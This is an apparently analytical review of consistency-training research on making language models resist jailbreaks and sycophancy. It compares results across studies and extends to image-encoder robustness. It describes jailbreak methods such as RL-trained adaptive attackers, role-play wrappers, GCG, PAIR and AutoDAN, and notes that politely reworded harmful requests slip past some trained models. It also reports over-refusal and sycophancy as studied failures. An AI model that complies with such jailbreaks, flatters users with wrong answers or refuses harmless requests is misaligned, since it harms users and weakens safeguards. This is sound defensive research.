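The introduction probably repeats the abstract's figure with success and failure swapped, since BCT stops most attacks everywhere else in the paper. The abstract's 87% also doesn't match the appendix, where the average defence success is 90.4%, or 85.5% without gpt-oss-20b.

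The appendix is the most credible of the four because it lists a figure for every model and its confidence intervals match 14 and 10 breaks among 83 behaviours. The results section's 12% and 4% match the appendix's adaptive and fixed ASRs for Qwen3-8B (12.0% and 4.1%). Someone may have copied the wrong cells, or the text may describe an earlier run.

OPCT did better than BCT on average in all four versions, but the size of its advantage varies between them. This discrepancy matters most for Qwen3-8B. In the appendix figures, the attacker broke ten behaviours after BCT and one after OPCT, and the confidence intervals (6.7% to 20.8% and 0.2% to 6.5%) do not overlap. In the results section's figures, it broke about three and one, a difference that could easily be chance. On Qwen3-4B, OPCT has a clear advantage in both sets of figures.

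### How hard the attacker tried

The attacker in the adaptive test had been trained with reinforcement learning and had 40 attempts instead of one, so the rise in ASR from the fixed test reflects both changes. On the untrained models, the extra attempts alone could explain most of the rise. If every attempt on Qwen3-4B had the same 31.6% chance of success as a fixed jailbreak, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 98% of the time. Testing the attacker with 40 attempts before its reinforcement learning would show how much that training added.

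The attacker may have learned least from the best-defended models. Its reinforcement learning compares eight sessions on the same behaviour and makes the attacker more likely to write as it did in the higher-scoring ones. If the defended model refuses everything, all eight sessions score zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. A penalty also kept the attacker's writing close to that of the original Qwen2.5-7B, which limited the range of attacks it could try. The attacker can therefore fail because it never had a first success to learn from, much as the 10-step attacks on images failed because they stopped too soon.

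Evaluators could check this by plotting each attacker's reward during training. If the reward against the OPCT model stayed at zero, the 0% attack success rate would mainly reflect how little the attacker had learned. Evaluators could also take an attacker that had already succeeded against the BCT model and train it further against the OPCT model. These checks matter because adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences (Nasr et al., 2025).

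### How new the attacks were

The harmful behaviours in the evaluation were new to the defended models, but all came from HarmBench, so they were similar in style.

The wording was also new, but less so than a reader might expect from the word "adaptive". The attacker worked from example jailbreaks, which at first came from the defended models' own training behaviours. Many of the published jailbreaks failed even on undefended models, so Han and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to generate replacement training jailbreaks, with the same instructions they later gave the adaptive attacker. The defended models had therefore trained partly on the output of an earlier version of their attacker, which makes the test easier than one with an unrelated attacker.

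The type of attack was not new. The fixed jailbreaks all used role-play or scenarios, with no optimised suffixes or ciphers. The adaptive attacker could write any text, so its threat model was formally broader than the one in training. But its examples steered it towards role-play, and trying a different approach helped only if that approach scored higher. Sorting its successful prompts by type would show whether any used something other than role-play or scenarios.

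The experiment shows that OPCT can protect against new requests and optimised wording within one family of jailbreaks. This is a stronger result than a fixed list could give, and BCT failed on the two Qwen models, so it was not trivial to achieve. The experiment does not show whether the same models would resist an attack from another family.

The models may also have learned to refuse role-play in general, because all the training pairs contained harmful requests. Han and colleagues write that BCT made gpt-oss-20b refuse harmless requests far more often, but they give no refusal rates on harmless role-play for any of the jailbreak-trained models.

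Irpan and colleagues trained on a wider range of jailbreaks, including role-play, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, and harmful requests hidden among harmless ones. To test generalisation, they evaluated a mixture of jailbreaks that the models had seen in training and others that they had not. None of their results separates the two groups, so the overall ASR can't show how well the protection transferred. If a share u of the test prompts used unseen jailbreaks, then

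overall ASR = (1 − u) · ASR(seen) + u · ASR(unseen)

After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ASR of 2.9% on one of the two test sets. If half the prompts used unseen jailbreaks, the ASR on those could be between 0% and 5.8%. If only a tenth did, it could be as high as 29%. Reporting the existing results separately for seen and unseen jailbreaks would answer the question for this set of jailbreaks. An adaptive test would still be needed, because Irpan and colleagues did not optimise the jailbreaks against the trained models.

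### From perturbed word vectors to written jailbreaks

An experiment on adversarial training comes closer to testing transfer between types of attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on perturbations that no user could type. The training code slightly shifted the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, in the direction that made a harmful reply most likely, and then trained the model to refuse anyway. This takes far less computation than searching for harmful text at every training step. The experiment tested whether the protection would extend to attacks made of ordinary tokens.

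Their first method, CAT, makes a fixed refusal more likely under the perturbation and a harmful reply less likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The second, CAPO, is nearer to consistency training because it compares the perturbed prompt with the clean one. Let r be the refusal, a the harmful reply, p the model in training and p₀ the starting model. CAPO computes

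h = ln[ p(r | perturbed) / p(a | perturbed) ] − ln[ p₀(r | clean) / p₀(a | clean) ]

and penalises the squared difference between h and 1/(2β), where β is a setting chosen in advance. If the aim were pure consistency, the target for h would be zero, and the model would prefer refusal exactly as strongly under attack as the starting model did on the clean prompt. CAPO asks for more. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the odds of refusing rather than complying should be about 7.4 times those on the clean prompt. The refusal is also a fixed sentence rather than the model's own response, so neither method is consistency training in the strict sense.

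Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models with three attacks that produce text. GCG appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the jailbreak after each failure. The table gives the ASR on 40 harmful behaviours and the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered, both as percentages.

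| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
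| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 64 |

Training on perturbed vectors protected against written attacks, and it made GCG much less successful on all three models. The perturbations were necessary, because finetuning Gemma with the CAPO loss but without any attack did not make it more robust.

CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini and barely changed it on Mistral-7B, while CAPO cut it to nearly zero on both. CAT may have been weak partly because PAIR writes a fluent scenario that changes the meaning of the whole prompt, whereas an appended string is closer to the small perturbations used in training. The loss also matters, because CAPO used the same kind of perturbation as CAT and did much better. On Mistral-7B, part of CAPO's success may be over-refusal, since the model also stopped answering about a third of harmless requests.

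By contrast, training on only one type of written attack can leave a model vulnerable to others. Other researchers had used a method called R2D2 to finetune the Mistral-7B base model against GCG's strings. When Xhonneux and colleagues tested this model, GCG never broke it, but PAIR still often did. Their text puts PAIR's ASR at 40% and their chart puts it at 60%, but the model's protection against PAIR was weak on either figure. The text and chart also disagree about Zephyr-7B after CAT, with 10% in the text and 0% in the chart.

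Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector perturbations and its loss under GCG, and suggest using vector perturbations as a stand-in for GCG because they need less compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size yields with four data points, all from versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. Protection also transferred most reliably to GCG. The correlation therefore doesn't support using vector perturbations to predict how a model will do against PAIR.

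While chatting with their own models and the R2D2 model, Xhonneux and colleagues noticed a failure that an attacker could exploit without any optimisation. The models tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, even harmless ones such as asking for a story, and to answer the same requests phrased as polite questions, even harmful ones. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands. They came from HarmBench, which also supplied the harmful requests for the consistency training of Han and colleagues and of Irpan and colleagues. The jailbreaks in those two studies vary the phrasing more than plain commands do, which may prevent the same failure. Testing this with politely reworded requests would take little effort.

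## Does it work on larger models and on differently built ones?

Consistency training works on models ranging from 2 billion parameters (trained weights) to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, and on several architectures. But model size poorly predicts how well the training works, and two groups report opposite results for the same model. The researchers reran the training on each model, so all of these experiments test whether the method transfers.

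### From a small Gemma to Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues trained four of Google's open Gemma models and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's step-by-step thinking switched off. For sycophancy, they trained on multiple-choice questions that included a user's hint and tested on MMLU questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They tried several learning rates (training step sizes) for each method and reported the best run.

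They also tested direct preference optimisation and ordinary finetuning on old responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the suggested wrong answer, so higher is better.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | Preference optimisation | Old responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
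| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

BCT reduced how often the model took the suggestion by 25% and 32% on the smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, 31% and 36% on the smaller and larger Gemma 3 models, and 23% on Gemini. The reduction was slightly greater on the larger model in each Gemma generation, but it was smallest on Gemini.

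These figures understate the effect, because a model would sometimes pick the suggested option even without the hint. If a model's mistakes on clean questions are spread evenly across the three wrong options, untrained Gemini, with an accuracy of 90.3%, would pick the suggested option about 3.2% of the time. Subtracting this baseline for each model gives reductions of 33% to 45%. Gemma 2 2B and Gemini both have the smallest reduction, so there is still no steady trend with size.

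The other methods' results varied more between models. ACT did about as well as BCT on the Gemma models, but its gain on Gemini was within the margin of error, and Gemini's accuracy on clean questions fell to 87.8%. The paper's claim that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well therefore holds only for the Gemma models. Preference optimisation gave the best result on the smallest model but made Gemini take the suggestion 27% of the time instead of 14%. Finetuning on GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses cut Gemini's accuracy to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT. This supports using the model's own responses as targets.

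Irpan and colleagues built 1,068 test prompts by adding jailbreaks to harmful requests from the ClearHarm collection. They measured over-refusal on 191 harmless requests chosen because they look harmful, such as those in the XSTest collection. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on ClearHarm and the share of harmless requests answered, averaged over two collections, both as percentages.

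| Model | ASR: untrained | BCT | ACT | Harmless answered: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 | 93.8 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 93.8 | 75.5 | 88.3 |

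BCT greatly reduced the ASR on every model, but the model's generation mattered more than its size. Gemma 2 2B ended with a lower ASR than Gemma 3 27B, which is more than ten times as large. The difference between generations is even clearer for ACT, after which the ASR was 14% to 17% on Gemma 2 and 56% to 72% on Gemma 3. The Gemma 2 models were already more cautious before training, refusing about one in six harmless requests.

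On a second test of 2,040 jailbreak attempts from the WildguardTest collection, the ASR after BCT was 17% to 20% on the Gemma models and 8.4% on Gemini. Averaged over both tests, Gemini's ASR fell from 57.5% to 5.7% with BCT and to 38.1% with ACT. Using both methods gave 6.6%, no better than BCT alone.

BCT increased over-refusal much more on Gemini than on the Gemma models. The share of harmless requests answered fell by 18 percentage points on Gemini, compared with 3 to 5 points on the others. Some of this drop comes from how Irpan and colleagues chose the final run, since other settings led to less over-refusal but smaller safety gains. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for Gemini's 75.5% answer rate runs from 66.5% to 83.8%. In a check on difficult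 cases, the researchers agreed with only 79% of the automated judge's verdicts about harmless requests, compared with 91% for harmful ones.

Gemini also seems to have lost some general knowledge. It scored 85.4% on MMLU after BCT on jailbreaks, compared with 90.3% for the untrained model in the sycophancy experiments. Neither Gemma 3 model showed such a loss. Training Gemini on its own refusals had no clear advantage here either. Targets from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a weaker defence, with an average ASR of about 13%, but less over-refusal, with 85% of harmless requests answered.

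Experiments with adversarial training, a related method, also suggest that size alone doesn't make a model robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2025) studied several model families on classification tasks such as spam detection. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust, but more computation. Attacks also succeeded steadily more often as attackers used more computation, even against trained models. Adversarial training uses correct labels, so these results may not carry over to consistency training, but they suggest that a larger model could need fewer clean and perturbed pairs.

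### Opposite results for Gemma 3 27B

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks and found no benefit. Its ASR on ClearHarm was 49% before training and 51% after. On two other collections, ASR went from 34% to 33% and from 29% to 37%. The table compares this 2026 experiment with the 2025 one by Irpan and colleagues.

| | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
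| ClearHarm ASR before and after BCT | 76.4%, 11.0% | 49%, 51% |
| Source of training requests | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
| Training data after filtering | 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model | 164 requests, each with up to four wrappers |
| Weights trained | All weights in the attention layers | Small adapters in the attention layers |
| Learning rate | Best of several | No search described for BCT |
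| ClearHarm test | 1,068 prompts with jailbreaks | 100 prompts, no jailbreaks described |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Chance doesn't explain the conflict. With 100 test prompts, the margin of error around 51% is about 10 points either way. If BCT had cut the ASR by 86%, as in the 2025 experiment, the ASR would have fallen to about 7%, well below that range.

The test prompts are a more likely explanation. The untrained model's ASR was 76% in one experiment and 49% in the other, so the two ClearHarm tests must differ. Gautam and colleagues describe adding wrappers to the training requests but not to the test requests. BCT trains the model to treat a wrapped request as it already treats the bare one, so if they tested on bare requests, BCT should leave the ASR unchanged.

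The attention variant, AttCT, should also leave behaviour on bare requests unchanged, but it reduced the ASR on the same test from 49% to 24%, which seems to count against this explanation. However, the results for all five models in the study suggest that this reduction may be a side effect. The table shows each model's ASR on ClearHarm in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | MLP variant | AttCT |
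|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51 | 61 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 | 51 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 27 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 34 | 36 | 30 |

After AttCT, every model had an ASR between 23% and 31%, whatever its rate before training. Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything, became much less safe. If AttCT restored each model's own behaviour on clean requests, we would not expect five different models to end up at nearly the same rate. The paper's summary table also lists jailbreak results for ACT, but they are identical to BCT's, and according to the appendix, ACT was not tested on jailbreaks.

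Alternatively, the BCT runs may have been too weak. In the same study, BCT also failed to reduce Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy on MMLU, which Irpan and colleagues had cut by about a third. Too few updates can't be the reason, because the 2026 jailbreak runs took 500 steps and the 2025 runs took between about 100 and 330. A low learning rate could be the reason, but Gautam and colleagues don't give the rate for BCT on jailbreaks. They used 3×10⁻⁶ when tuning their two new methods, but up to 2×10⁻⁴ in the persona experiment, where BCT worked perfectly. Still, the jailbreak training clearly changed Gemma 3 27B, whose frustration score fell sharply.

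Researchers could settle much of this by giving the BCT-trained model from 2026 the same ClearHarm requests with and without jailbreaks and reporting the two rates separately. If the rate fell only for requests with jailbreaks, the cause of the conflict would be the test, and if it fell for neither, the cause would be the training.

The study's sycophancy results also vary between models. On held-out hints, the biased reasoning rate (BRR) ratio after BCT was 0.53 on Qwen3-4B and 0.66 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 27B, but 0.96 on Gemma 3 4B and 1.07 on Qwen3-8B. BCT therefore reduced biased reasoning in one Qwen model and slightly increased it in the other. ACT and AttCT brought the BRR below 2.5 percentage points on all five models. In the 2025 results, by contrast, BCT and ACT worked about equally well on the Gemma models.

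Gautam and colleagues conclude that none of this training reduced general ability, but their evidence for the Gemma models is doubtful. On three benchmarks with 500 questions each, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.589 overall before training and exactly the same after each of eight training runs. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.399 every time. On MMLU, however, four of those trained versions of Gemma 3 27B scored between 72.5% and 75.3%, so training did change some of their answers. Perhaps the evaluation on the three benchmarks ran the Gemma models without their trained adapters.

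### Three families under on-policy training

In their sycophancy tests, Han and colleagues compared BCT and on-policy consistency training (OPCT) on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all with reasoning switched on. The sycophancy rate below is the percentage of questions on which the model gave the user's wrong answer, and the BRR is in percentage points.

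| Model | Sycophancy rate: untrained | BCT | OPCT | BRR: untrained | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

OPCT had a similar effect on all three models, reducing the BRR by 74% to 79%, while BCT reduced it by 36% to 50%. These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives higher ranges, 76% to 85% for OPCT and 36% to 72% for BCT. The results are good evidence that the method transfers between model families, although each comes from a single training run.

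Jailbreak training is a harder test because it can damage other abilities. OPCT also resisted an adaptive attacker better than BCT did, but the side effects varied widely between models. The next table gives percentage scores on GPQA-Diamond (science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and IFEval (prompts with precise formatting instructions).

| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
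| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

After BCT, gpt-oss-20b also collapsed at following instructions, where its score fell to 10.2%. (The paper's text describes its scores on all three tests as single digits.) OPCT avoided this collapse, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 19 points on science and 22 on mathematics, and it made all three models worse at following instructions.

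The kind of damage may depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Qwen3-4B, a version without a reasoning mode, kept its science and mathematics scores but lost almost half its instruction-following score. Qwen3-8B ran with reasoning and showed the opposite pattern. Refusals need little reasoning, so a reasoning model trained repeatedly on them could learn to reason less on every task, though nobody has tested this explanation.

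The differences could also come from the training settings. BCT used five passes over the data on Qwen3-4B, six on Qwen3-8B and nine on gpt-oss-20b, so the most damaged model was also trained for the most passes. But gpt-oss-20b seems easily damaged even by lighter training. A single pass of BCT on sycophancy data, at a fifth of the learning rate, still lowered its scores by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the untrained model's.

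Anyone repeating OPCT on another model would need to tune it again. In the jailbreak experiments, the settings varied between models, with the number of passes over the data ranging from 5 on gpt-oss-20b to 18 on Qwen3-4B. For the sycophancy runs, the paper gives a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶ in one place and 5×10⁻⁵ in another.

### Which designs the experiments cover

Most of the models above, including the Gemma, Llama and Qwen3 models, are dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-20b are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters but uses fewer than 4 billion for any one token. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B is a hybrid that also has experts but replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which compress the earlier text into a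 running summary of fixed size.

The results on gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron show that methods that act on outputs can work in both designs. BCT and OPCT need only text and token probabilities, so they don't depend on the network's internals. The evidence for internal methods is much narrower. ACT has been tested on a mixture-of-experts model only once, on Gemini, where it hardly reduced sycophancy, and Gautam and colleagues tested their two variants only on dense models.

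Some of these methods may be hard to apply to differently built models. AttCT compares attention weights, which Mamba layers don't have. The MLP variant compares activations inside the feed-forward block, but in a mixture-of-experts model, the router might send the same token to different experts on the clean and wrapped prompts, and activations from different experts aren't directly comparable. ACT avoids both problems because it compares the residual stream, which all these designs have.

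None of the experiments includes a diffusion language model, which starts from masked or noisy text and fills it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. BCT should be the easiest method to adapt, since it needs only a target response and the model's usual training loss. OPCT is harder to adapt because it needs the probability of each token given the previous ones, which a diffusion model doesn't directly provide. Diffusion models also usually let prompt tokens attend to the response, so an attacker's prefilled reply could change the activations on the prompt. ACT might then have a difference to correct, whereas in a left-to-right model the prefill doesn't affect those activations.

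The experiments show little about how reasoning affects the training, because no model was run with reasoning both on and off. Gemini ran without it, and the three models in the on-policy sycophancy experiment ran with it. Reasoning could help a model detect that a hint is wrong, or give it more room to justify accepting the hint. Separating these effects would require training one model the same way in both modes.

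None of these studies used full finetuning either. Irpan and colleagues trained the attention layers and left the feed-forward layers fixed, while the other two groups trained small adapters. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that full finetuning may behave differently. Their tests on Gemma 3 4B suggest that adapter placement can matter. With the MLP variant, the BRR after training was 7.0 points when they adapted two attention matrices and 3.6 when they adapted all four. With AttCT, making the adapters four times larger made almost no difference. Training every weight could strengthen the protection, but it could also increase the damage to other abilities.

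The evidence is thinnest for very large models. The largest open model in these three studies is Qwen3-32B. Gautam and colleagues trained a trigger into it, then used BCT to remove the trigger. Africa and Mani's experiments with misaligned models go up to 70 billion parameters, but with only one training run at that size. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only commercial model in the three studies, and none of them includes a later frontier model.

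## Does it carry over to images, audio and other inputs?

Experiments on image models give good evidence that consistency training works on images when researchers repeat the training there. They also give some evidence that a component trained this way, such as the part of a model that reads images, keeps its protection inside a larger system. None of them tests whether training on typed prompts protects a model against hints or attacks that arrive in a picture or a recording, which would require training a model on one kind of input and attacking it through another.

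### What counts as the same input

An image is a grid of numbers, so researchers can make a perturbation as small as they like. They usually cap the change to each colour value, for example at 4/255 of the full range. People can hardly see such a change, so the cap ensures that the right answer stays the same. For a recording, researchers can cap the loudness of the added noise relative to the signal.

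Text has no such cap. The smallest edit changes a character or a word, and adding "not" can reverse the answer. Someone therefore has to judge whether an edit preserves the meaning, or measure the change in meaning indirectly. Gao, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *Robust Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models with Mild Semantic Noise*, measured how far different edits shift a model's internal representation of a class description. Shuffling the words gave a shift of 0.057, dropping words 0.020 and replacing words with synonyms 0.009. Their own perturbation, which blends in a little of another description of the same class, gave about 0.000006. They penalise the KL divergence between clean and perturbed predictions. A perturbation this weak almost certainly preserves the meaning, but it also leaves the predictions nearly unchanged, so the penalty has little to correct.

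Visible changes to images, such as fog or heavy blur, need the same kind of judgement as changes to text, because no cap on pixel values separates a foggy photograph of a dog from one where the fog hides the dog completely.

### Damaged photographs

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed a consistency method for ordinary image damage such as fog, blur and sensor noise. For each training photograph, the code makes two altered copies. It runs the photograph through three random chains of one to three edits, such as rotation, blends the three results with random weights, and then blends in some of the original. Blending gives variety without long chains of edits, which can make a picture unrecognisable. The loss is

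L = J( p(x), y ) + λ · JS( p(x), p(x₁), p(x₂) )

Here J is the ordinary loss on the correct label y, p(x) is the prediction for the clean photograph, and x₁ and x₂ are the altered copies. The Jensen–Shannon term compares all three predictions. J compares the label only with the prediction for the clean photograph, so the altered copies affect training only through the Jensen–Shannon term.

The test sets CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small photographs with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from training any edits that overlapped with these, including changes to contrast and brightness. Averaged over four network designs, error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5% with their method, and error on CIFAR-100-C fell from 55.6% to 38.3%. Adversarial training reduced these errors only to 27.2% and 55.2%. The same settings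 worked for all four designs, which is good evidence that the method transfers between networks.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the consistency loss. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) kept AugMix's altered images but replaced its Jensen–Shannon consistency loss with training on blends of two altered photographs. In its CIFAR-100 experiments, AugMix reduced error on damaged images from 49.08% to 32.22%. The replacement improved on AugMix by 2.31% on damaged images and 3.95% on clean ones, and used less computation. The variety of images may therefore matter more than the consistency loss.

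The choice of test corruptions also matters. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that even when a corruption is excluded from training, the network may have trained on something similar. They trained classifiers with different edits and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training sets included. Geometric edits helped a lot and colour edits did not. The training code overlaid several edited copies of each picture, which looks like motion blur when the copies are slightly shifted.

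To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues described each edit t by the average change it causes in a network's last hidden layer g:

f(t) = average over images of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Their minimal sample distance is the distance from the average test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 sampled training edits. They computed it for 512 training schemes, one for every combination of nine basic edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes with a smaller distance had clearly lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6). The nearest edit matters more than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they mixed two kinds of damage in training, error on one kind stayed low until that kind was almost absent from the mix.

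Mintun and colleagues then chose new corruptions that lie far from the standard ones by this measure. Training schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on them, although some still beat ordinary training. So the gain on the standard benchmark came partly from real generalisation and partly from training edits that happened to resemble the test corruptions.

This is the overlap argument for shared routes, except that it uses a measured distance instead of a dot product. Researchers could apply it to prompts by averaging the change that each type of hint causes in a language model's activations, measuring the distances between those averages, and comparing them with how much training on one type protects against the others. These distances might explain why Chua and colleagues' results on untrained biases were uneven, since how similar two biases are inside the network may differ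 from how similar they look to a reader.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply consistency training to encoders, the networks that turn an image into a vector for other programs to use. They tested six encoders from OpenAI and Meta on nine common kinds of image edit. One of OpenAI's encoders labelled 68.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but 65.1% after JPEG compression and 59.0% after a blur that imitates frosted glass. Larger encoders were generally less robust in OpenAI's family and more robust in Meta's, so size does not reliably predict robustness in encoders, just as it doesn't in language models.

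Liu and colleagues then finetuned OpenAI's encoder on 20,000 unlabelled photographs, by default with JPEG compression as the perturbation. If f is the encoder in training, f₀ the original and x′ the edited photograph, the loss is

L = − mean cos( f(x), f(x′) ) − λ · mean cos( f₀(x), f(x) )

The first term pulls the vectors for the clean and edited photographs together. The second keeps clean vectors near their original values, so the encoder can't give every photograph the same vector. With λ = 1, the vectors for compressed and clean photographs moved closer together, and accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed. With λ = 0, the encoder became robust but less useful.

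The improvement also appeared on photographs of food, although the training photographs came from ImageNet. This shows transfer to new images but not to new kinds of edit. Liu and colleagues say they study robustness within the training distribution. To test whether protection spreads to other edits, they would have to train on one and test on another, for example compression and then glass blur, and report accuracy on the edited photographs as well as the distance between vectors.

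### Image encoders under attack

The most widely used encoder of this kind is the image half of CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP can therefore classify a photograph without further training, by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. An attacker can reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero by changing each colour value by up to 4 levels.

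Two methods of finetuning CLIP against such attacks show where consistency training differs from adversarial training on labels. FARE, which *Robust CLIP* (2024) introduced, minimises

L = E[ max over δ of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖² ]

where δ ranges over all perturbations within the size limit. The training code searches for the change that moves the photograph's vector furthest from the original encoder's clean vector, then trains the encoder to undo that movement. FARE is close to an image version of activation consistency training (ACT), with a worst-case perturbation in place of a fixed wrapper. It needs no labels or captions.

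TeCoA uses the same kind of search, but it trains the encoder to move the attacked photograph's vector towards the text vector of the correct label and away from those of wrong labels. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this was meant to preserve the match between images and text that ordinary adversarial training destroys in CLIP. TeCoA is still adversarial training on labels, because its target is the correct label, whereas FARE's target is the original encoder's vector for the clean photograph.

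*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods after training each on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, with attacks limited to 4/255. It also tested TGA, a text-guided method, and introduced its own, R-Adapt+. R-Adapt+ leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, filters fine detail out of the image and mixes a fixed pattern into the first attention layer. It learns that pattern from 2,000 labelled photographs that have been attacked, so it isn't consistency training either. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 datasets, with attacks again limited to 4/255.

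| Encoder | Clean images | Main attack | Most damaging attack reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| TGA | 56.3 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 57.2 | 53.5 |

FARE beat TeCoA on both clean and attacked images, but its loss of clean accuracy was still large, at 13.6 percentage points compared with 20.2 for TeCoA. FARE may have lost less because it trains the model to preserve CLIP's whole original embedding vector, whereas TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels, which cover a thousand categories and not the rest of what CLIP learned.

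The last column changes the comparison with R-Adapt+. Nie and colleagues report 57.2% for R-Adapt+ under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, but this figure equals their result for just one of those attacks. A simpler attack called PGD reduced R-Adapt+ to 53.5%, so it is robust on at most 53.5% of images, and FARE on at most 52.8%. The main advantage of R-Adapt+ is therefore its accuracy on clean images rather than its robustness.

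The results also need a stronger test, because TeCoA's accuracy under PGD barely fell, from 48.7% to 48.4%, when the perturbation limit rose from 1/255 to 4/255. Training at 4/255 should reduce the drop somewhat, but Carlini and colleagues' check with larger limits would show whether the attacks were working properly.

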